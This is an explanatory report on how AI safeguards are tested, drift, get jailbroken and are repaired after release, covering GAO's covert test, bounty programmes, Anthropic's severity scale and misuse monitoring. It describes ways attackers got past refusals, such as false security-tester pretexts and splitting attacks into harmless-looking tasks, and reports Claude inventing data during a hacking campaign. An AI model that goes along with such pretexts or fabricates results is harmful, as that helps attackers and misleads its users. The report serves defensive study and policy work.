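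Developers can train on the public evaluations but not on Gray Swan's private ones, though outsiders can't check the quality of the private questions. Gray Swan is also a supporting partner of the Artificial Analysis project, as are several AI developers, and Nvidia and Microsoft helped to develop its classification of risks. Because of these connections, agreement between the two rankings would be weaker evidence than agreement between rankings from unconnected organisations.

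### Safeguards that change after the test

SecureBio now runs its 542 BioTIER requests regularly to track how safeguards change after release. In the week from 29 October to 5 November 2026, the share of harmless and borderline questions that Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its refusal rate for hazardous requests barely changed. Anthropic said in the documentation for its next release, four days later, that it had continued to reduce false positives.

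Safeguards can weaken after release. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous requests in early October but only about 80% a month later, when it also answered slightly more of the harmless ones. SecureBio traced the changes in both Opus and Grok to the number of requests blocked outside the model, so the developers had probably adjusted their filters.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed more. Its refusal rate on hazardous requests rose from 46% to 74% between two runs, and blocks by a separate filter almost entirely replaced refusals written by the model. Timm and colleagues also found such a filter blocking nearly all plain biology requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who had tested only at launch would have missed the filter and underestimated the model's biology protections.

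The 19-point rise for Opus 5.5 is far too large to be due to chance. For Gemini, the switch from the model's own refusals to a separate filter is even better evidence that the safeguards changed.

### A government test in disguise

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most-used AI platforms without identifying itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public in November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible plans for attacks, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two for attacks on the electrical grid.

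In each case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts. This is a stronger check than an automated grader provides, though nobody can test such a plan fully.

The platforms helped mainly by saving time. According to the GAO summary, the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

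This result is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood every attack, because the two tests defined success differently. FAR.AI looked for one fixed technique that worked on at least 54 of 72 requests in a domain, whereas the investigators needed only one plan and could change their approach whenever a platform refused. Someone planning a single real-world attack is in a position closer to the investigators'. FAR.AI also tested newer models, in five domains where developers have concentrated their defences, and none of those domains covers a firearms attack on a substation.

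GAO did not name the platform behind each result and tried the bomb scenario on only two of the four, so its results can't be used to rank them. Company officials generally replied that they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also sent written comments, which GAO published with the report.

### Bans, products and patches

The GAO test included the risk of losing an account, which benchmarks usually leave out. FAR.AI's formula covers only the price of queries. In FAR.AI's random search, the first round alone took about 635 harmful requests for each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 2,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unless an ordinary customer had a finished jailbreak to copy, a developer might ban them long before they sent that many requests, and getting new accounts could cost far more than $58.

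FAR.AI also sent its requests through the developers' programming interfaces, so its results may not hold for consumer products with different filters or tools. It mostly used high reasoning settings because models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so a product with a lower setting may be easier to jailbreak than the leaderboard suggests.

Publishing a test can reduce its value. The companies now have the details of FAR.AI's attacks and may patch only those. If Grok or Gemini does much better next time, FAR.AI will need new attacks to tell whether the improvement is general. FAR.AI recommends that developers turn each reported jailbreak into a family of related tests.

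Some developers have not fixed even publicly known jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's May 2026 report on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked without modification.

A high refusal rate on plain requests can be just as misleading. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that this Chinese model gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests. Using the same short attack every time raised that rate to as much as 99.4%.

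## Collecting, rating and repairing jailbreaks after release

When an outsider finds a jailbreak in a released model, the developer's staff have to receive the report, reproduce the attack, judge how serious it is, repair the safeguards and test the repair. They also have to decide whom to tell. The jailbreak keeps working until they repair the safeguards, and some reports are received but go no further.

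### Where a report can go

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks. Both know the process well and have an interest in changing it.

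The two companies' main programmes for jailbreaks differ in scope, pay and confidentiality.

| Programme | Who may report | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 in earlier private bounties | Non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which covers even repaired jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; reporters may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |
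| OpenAI, for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | NDA |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes applications all year and invites successful applicants through HackerOne, which hosts bounties. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the top prize. The earlier version had run for about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A prompt that got four answers might have earned a smaller award or nothing, although four answers could be very useful to an attacker.

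OpenAI also runs a public programme, but it excludes most jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* says the company will not, for example, reward making a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. The company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams share the job of sorting submissions.

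Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products because it thinks jailbreaks need long-term research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that users can flag a bad answer but cannot describe the technique that produced it. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

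Smaller companies often have no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no such channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

The NDAs are the most contested part of the bounties. Secrecy makes sense until the developer repairs a jailbreak, because publishing it would also give it to attackers. But both companies' agreements continue to apply after the repair, when that reason mostly disappears. Software researchers have traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and then published. Some capable people may refuse to join on the current terms, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence for this is mainly comments on an online forum.

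The agreements also make the bounties hard to judge from outside. Anthropic has published detailed results from the bounties it used to develop its classifiers, but there is no regular public count of the jailbreaks found through the standing programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want statistics for each model on how many jailbreaks people report, how serious they are and how long repairs take. Developers could publish these statistics without revealing any prompts.

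### What carries over from software security

Software companies have handled reports of this kind for decades. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, which considered how far the same methods could help with AI safeguards. They proposed principles for bounty programmes and disclosure programmes that cover safeguard bypasses. In software, a disclosure programme usually accepts reports without paying for them. According to Professional Security, they drew on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

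Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that they hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after deployment. They also warned that developers might mishandle reports if they had not prepared first. For example, a company with only two people to read reports would struggle with a bounty that brings in 500 a week.

As with software flaws, a developer that accepts jailbreak reports needs a public address for them, staff who answer them and an agreed date for publication. The technical side of software disclosure fits jailbreaks less well, because an engineer can usually remove a software flaw by correcting particular lines of code. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the general bug bounty it launched on the platform Bugcrowd in April 2023, saying that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly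 fixed". OpenAI's biology bounty shows that a company can still pay for reports of such problems if it defines the target narrowly enough.

Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce. If a technique works 3% of the time, a staff member who tries it 20 times has about a 54% chance of never seeing it work, and might close a valid report. With 100 tries, that chance drops to about 5%. The person who found the jailbreak can prevent this mistake by saying how often it works.

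*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), the reporter would identify the system, give the times of the tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the reporter would add statistics on how often they appear for relevant prompts. If the developer's staff cannot reproduce an attack, the test times help them check whether a change to the classifiers since the test has already stopped it.

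### Terms of service and legal protection

Developers' usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers, so an independent tester has to break these policies to find anything worth reporting. Developers also monitor for repeated attempts. FAR.AI needed hundreds of harmful requests for each universal jailbreak it found in Grok 4.5, and an honest tester who sent that many would look much like a criminal to an automated system. The tester could lose the account and any ordinary work that depends on it, and might face a claim for breach of contract or under computer-misuse law.

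Many companies protect people who look for ordinary software flaws. For example, Anthropic welcomes good-faith research into the security of its systems in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). But developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that any legal protection in those programmes may therefore not clearly apply to people who look for them.

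Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws and provide a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. They also recommend rules of engagement that tell researchers what they may do. The threat of legal action mostly deters people who would have reported what they found, and does little to stop someone already planning a crime. Removing it for good-faith testers should therefore bring in more reports without attracting many more attackers.

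Developers have reasons to be careful about inviting outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, and a developer cannot easily check the claim afterwards. Even an honest tester may end up with dangerous instructions on a laptop. A broad invitation may also attract many weak reports, leaving staff less time for serious ones.

Registration would help with the first problem, because a developer could protect only people who had given their names and accepted limits on what they test and keep. The developer would also have to exempt their accounts from automatic bans, since a promise not to sue does not stop a monitoring system from closing an account. For material too dangerous to share, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret permanently but letting researchers describe their work in general terms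 after the repair or after an agreed period. This seems reasonable, because the public can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is another reason companies don't acknowledge reports. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

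### Anthropic's severity scale

Once staff have confirmed a jailbreak, they have to decide how urgently to act. In early July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

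- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
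- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique is. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

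The assessor may raise the level but not lower it. A single dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can justify raising it even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that no repair is likely soon, or that the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another open finding. The rule makes it harder for a developer to argue for lowering an embarrassing level, although the developer still chooses the four scores that produce it.

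*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of the draft's worked examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

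Anthropic gives examples involving Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain and severity would both have been high. If someone jailbroke a present-day model and it found the same flaw, the capability gain would be 0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even though the model had produced the same answer. The rule against lowering a level therefore applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment can reach a much lower level.

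Discoverability can move the score in the other direction. A technique gets 0 on that axis when a researcher reports it privately, and it gets the full score once someone posts it online. A developer should therefore repeat the assessment when a technique leaks or when another company releases a stronger model.

Measuring capability gain against existing tools is sensible when a developer must choose which of two jailbreaks to repair first, but it is a poor measure of the total danger from the industry's models. Suppose three companies' models can all be jailbroken to write the same exploit. Each company could score its own jailbreak at 0 because the other two models could write the exploit too, and none would have an urgent reason to repair its model. The draft also leaves open whether a rival's model counts as an existing tool if it gives the answer only when jailbroken.

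### The Forum's version and the critics

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and names three criteria: capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes, but Ferreira names no counterpart to discoverability. A rating that ignored discoverability would not change when someone posted the technique online. This would make jailbreaks easier to compare, but the rating would be less useful for deciding which ones need urgent repair.

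Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to Anthropic's proposal, calls the four criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. Many companies repaired flaws in order of score without checking whether anyone was exploiting them or whether the affected machines were reachable from the internet. The US government has since stopped using CVSS scores to set its agencies' repair deadlines.

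Anthropic's scale similarly leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live servers than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves, and Resilient Cyber notes that most never did this with CVSS. Judging by Ferreira's report, the same objection probably applies to the Forum's criteria.

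The article's writer also objects to developers controlling a scale that measures their own failures, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader scale called AIVSS. The writer is a founding member of the AIVSS project, so this is partly an argument for a rival scale. But the objection is fair, and it still applies to the Forum's version, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

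Neither developer-led scale appears to account for whether a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic's breadth axis counts the tasks and targets an attack works for, so a technique would score no higher for working on ten models than for working on one. An earlier scoring system from the bounty programme 0DIN, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives a technique a higher score the more models and vendors it affects.

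### Repairing the safeguards

Developers usually repair a jailbreak by retraining a classifier, which is quicker and less likely to have side effects than retraining the main model. One reported prompt is too little to train on, so engineers collect or generate many variants of it. They should keep some variants out of the training data and test the new classifier on those. If they test only on the reported prompt, a classifier that recognises only that prompt will pass.

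They also need fresh harmless examples. A classifier whose only new training data is 1,000 attacks disguised as debugging questions may learn to block debugging questions. Anthropic described how it corrected this kind of error when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out permitted uses in detail and asked inside and outside experts to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. The whole process took several weeks.

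The best-documented repair of a reported jailbreak is also Anthropic's. After Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. The repair was ready less than three weeks after the government acted on the report, within the one month that Clymer and colleagues assume for repairs in their safety case. But few jailbreak reports lead to government export controls, as this one did, and Anthropic had said in February that repairs to other jailbreaks were taking longer than it had hoped.

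The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in the report, so it is weak evidence about similar techniques. Even for that technique, how well the figure is supported depends on how many variants Anthropic tried. By the rule for tests without a success, about 300 independent variants would all have to fail to support a claim that at least 99% are blocked, with 95% confidence.

The repair also made the classifier block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. If the increase were one request in a thousand on a service that handled 10 million coding requests a day, the repair would block another 10,000 harmless requests a day. That could be worthwhile to stop a universal jailbreak, but it would not be worthwhile to stop a technique that, according to Anthropic, exposed only routine defensive work.

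Some evidence suggests that a quick repair can stop more than the reported attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave defenders one example of each of several jailbreak strategies. A language model generated many similar attacks, and the researchers trained an input classifier to block them. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 for less similar ones. If both sets had originally worked 60% of the time, the first would now work less than 0.25% of the time and the second less than 4%.

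The repair therefore generalised, but much less well to attacks that differed from the examples. The researchers also chose the test attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can try the repaired system, see which versions it blocks and keep changing the attack.

Combinations of reworded public jailbreaks broke two of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which suggests that some developers still make narrow repairs. FAR.AI did not run the original versions, so its results cannot show how much the rewording helped.

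No series of repairs can make a model completely secure. In June 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt, Resilient Cyber reports. The proof does not address how long an attacker would need to find a successful prompt, and repairs can still increase that time.

Each repair can also weaken an older one, because retraining changes what the classifier blocks. Developers can check for this by keeping every confirmed jailbreak and rerunning them all before each update. An outside retest is still useful, since the engineers who wrote the repair are likely to try the variants they already had in mind.

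### Telling other developers and the government

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as a problem that developers have to coordinate on, unlike a bug in one company's product. The biology and weapons bounties leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer may warn another, but the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly allow it.

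Developers can also warn each other through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged among its members, but outsiders cannot tell how much they use it. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the repaired safeguards for independent testing. It says it will begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to a power grid. It also says it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

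Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them by one standard, notify every affected developer at once and set a publication date. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. University researchers took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

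A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models at once, so thieves would have good reason to target it. It would also have to choose an embargo that suits companies with very different repair times. A short embargo would expose users of the slowest company's model, while a long one would remove much of the pressure to make repairs.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of this depends on the developer still controlling the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot change or delete the copies. It can add classifiers to its own hosted version and train its next model to resist the jailbreak, but these changes don't affect the copies people run on their own computers.

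Open-source software has a similar problem, since nobody can force users to install a security patch. But most users want to install it, because the flaw puts their own machines at risk. Someone who runs an open-weight model in order to misuse it benefits from the flaw, and so has good reason to keep the old version. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals, after which they no longer need a jailbreak. *Policy Pulse* points out that disclosure programmes now have to account for modified copies that no developer controls.

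Developers do not always make even the repairs that are still possible. *Security Stress Test* found that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have trained the model to resist it before publishing the weights. After publication, DeepSeek could protect only the people who chose to use its own service or download a corrected version.

Open-weight models also affect how developers rate jailbreaks of closed ones. *Policy Pulse* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, a jailbreak of a closed model that scores highly for capability gain today could score close to 0 within a year, because attackers could get the same help from a downloaded model.

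## Learning from real use

Developers learn about some safeguard failures from outsiders' reports and others by watching how people use their models. Usage records can show who tries to misuse a model and how, how far they get, and how many harmless users the safeguards block. Many misusers get past safeguards without a sophisticated jailbreak, by lying about the purpose of the work, dividing it into pieces that look harmless, or using somebody else's account.

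### From an automatic flag to a police report

Monitoring usually starts with an automatic detector, which scores messages or whole accounts and flags those above a threshold. Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They may also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because flags reveal only the kinds of misuse that the detector recognises. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* mentions further leads from the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

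If reviewers confirm a violation, the developer acts against the account. For example, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that people who look for child abuse images in ChatGPT would see a warning and lose access for 24 hours (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

Deciding whether to tell the police about a flagged account can matter more than detecting it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a person who, eight months later, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI said in a letter to a Canadian minister that it had sent the account to human reviewers and then banned it. It did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's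 Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the user later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named the suspect.

The detector worked in this case, so testing it alone would have missed the weaknesses in the later stages. The referral threshold was too high, and the ban did not keep the user out. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI has since lowered the threshold, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. OpenAI made this change voluntarily and can reverse it.

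OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The total does not show whether, with its lower threshold for referrals, OpenAI is reporting more dangerous people to the police or just more harmless ones. Regular reports are due to start in early 2027.

### Why most alarms are false

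Harmful conversations are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be true. At five minutes per conversation, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to read all the flagged conversations.

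The table shows what happens when one part of this invented example changes.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The detector catches every harmful conversation | 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The detector wrongly flags only 0.001% of harmless conversations | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| A second check keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones | 94 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
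| Twice as many conversations are harmful | 198 | 100,000 | 1 in 500 |

Cutting false alarms helps reviewers far more than catching a larger share of the harmful conversations, which makes little difference to them. Adding a second check is often the easier way to cut false alarms, although it may well wrongly flag the same harmless conversations as the first detector.

Doubling misuse raises the total number of flags by only about 0.1%. A developer that tracked only this total would miss the change, so the total is nearly useless as a measure of misuse until someone reviews the flagged content.

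Reviewing accounts instead of single conversations can help distinguish misuse from false alarms, though less than it would if false alarms were independent. In that case, a harmless user with 50 conversations would have about a 2 in 100,000 chance of three or more flags, while someone running a long hacking campaign might get dozens. In practice, the same users tend to set off false alarms repeatedly. A penetration tester whose work triggers the detector one day will probably do the same work the next, and can easily look like a persistent criminal.

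### Documented misuse and what tests had anticipated

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

The group got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. Its software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic, which spent the next ten days tracing the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

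Neither trick was new, but a red team that asks for one forbidden answer at a time does not test for them. Monitoring over time caught what the checks on single requests had missed, though only after the campaign was under way.

Outside experts questioned parts of this account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked their systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, and another, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

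The most disputed figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. Two academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* thought Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy. One of them, Seun Ajao, still found other details convincing, including the division of the attack into smaller tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results.

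These doubts weaken the claim about autonomy more than the evidence about safeguards. Anthropic had little reason to invent an admission that people had deceived its model, although a story about a powerful hacking agent is also good publicity. The company has since published more technical evidence. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators such as web domains and network addresses for several cases.

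One of those cases shows how misleading a refusal rate can be. An Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, which would look respectable in a pre-release test. But Anthropic found that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the actor spread the work over smaller, later sessions. The actor still got a working set of spying tools, including a program that recorded keystrokes. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so outsiders cannot tell how far the rate fell.

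Some of Anthropic's biology safeguards worked in real use, as pre-release tests were meant to show they would. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

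In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning avian influenza experiments with two of Anthropic's weaker models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help. The classifiers therefore reduced the help the researcher got without ending the project, which a count of successful jailbreaks would not show.

The classifier barely hindered two researchers working on toxins. Anthropic says this was "by design", because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these projects concerned new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. A red team could have found no flaws in the classifier and still missed the problem, which was Anthropic's choice of what the classifier should prevent. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It also withholds their institutions,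 countries and exact subjects, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking its judgement.

Real use can also show whether a model's help led to harm, which a jailbreak test does not measure. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation, built around a fake think tank, that seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

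### What banned accounts reveal

Records of banned accounts can help testers choose realistic requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the users had sought help with developing malware. Only 54 users (6.5%) had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, but they had the highest average risk scores. A test set of mostly malware requests would match the common cases but neglect the most dangerous ones.

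Simple signs of skill, such as the number of attack techniques used, were poor guides to danger. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, the same number as some users whom Guru and colleagues rated low-risk. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. This supports testing whole attacks from beginning to end, since testing techniques separately would not have distinguished the group from much less dangerous users.

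The number of bans does not measure how robust the safeguards are. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model one year and the developer catches and bans 20% of them. The next year, 500 people misuse it and the developer catches 60%. Bans rise from 200 to 300 although misuse has halved. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous, because it could mean fewer people are misusing the model or more of them are escaping notice.

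Guru and colleagues ran into this problem in their own data. The share of users they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The risk score also draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the scores even if users behaved the same way.

Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. It also found nine accounts belonging to a group developing a drone swarm, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Another hacker worked for a month entirely on access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off its rightful owner as well as the thief, and doesn't reveal how many other keys the thief holds.

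Published cases are an even more selective sample. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to analyse. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases can establish that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

The same report found no misuse of the company's strongest models, apart from one case in which someone copied a model's abilities without permission. This is weak evidence that those models' safeguards work, because the public had access to a model of that class for only the last few months of the period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected.

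### Estimating what the detectors miss

A developer can use planted test accounts to estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses. Testers open ordinary accounts and act out different kinds of misuse against machines set up for the purpose, without telling the monitoring staff which accounts are theirs. Suppose they plant 60 accounts, the detector flags 54, and reviewers ban 45 of those. The system has caught 75% of the planted accounts, and the developer can see that reviewers missed more of them (9) than the detector did (6).

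If the developer banned 300 real misusers over the same period, and caught them at the same rate as the test accounts, there were about 400 in all and it missed about 100. With only 60 test accounts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%, which puts the total between about 360 and 480. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved like real misusers. Testers can act out only the methods they have thought of, and the detector is most likely to miss methods nobody has thought of.

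Reading random conversations avoids this bias and is useful for studying common problems, such as everyday scams, but it is almost useless for finding rare ones, such as a handful of people seeking weapons. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, up to 0.03% of unflagged conversations could still be harmful, which would be 30,000 out of 100 million.

Another method estimates the total number of misusers by comparing two detectors. If one finds 60 misusers, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the detectors have found 80, so about 20 remain undetected. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The formula assumes that the detectors make unrelated errors and that every flag is correct, and neither assumption is likely to be true.

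The 2026 study *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* shows how badly these assumptions can fail. A list of telltale phrases flagged 2.12% of users' messages and a moderation classifier flagged 3.65%, but they agreed on only about 0.8%, mainly because they detect different things. A classifier for offensive content, for example, will miss a jailbreak attempt that contains no offensive words. Under the formula, such a small overlap would imply a huge amount of undetected abuse.

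Many of the flags were also wrong. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers reduced the estimated share of messages containing jailbreak attempts from 0.43% to 0.35%. For hate speech, only 1.3% of the phrase list's flags were correct. Using two detectors can therefore show what one of them misses, but it gives a reliable total only if people check the flags and the detectors look for the same thing in different ways.

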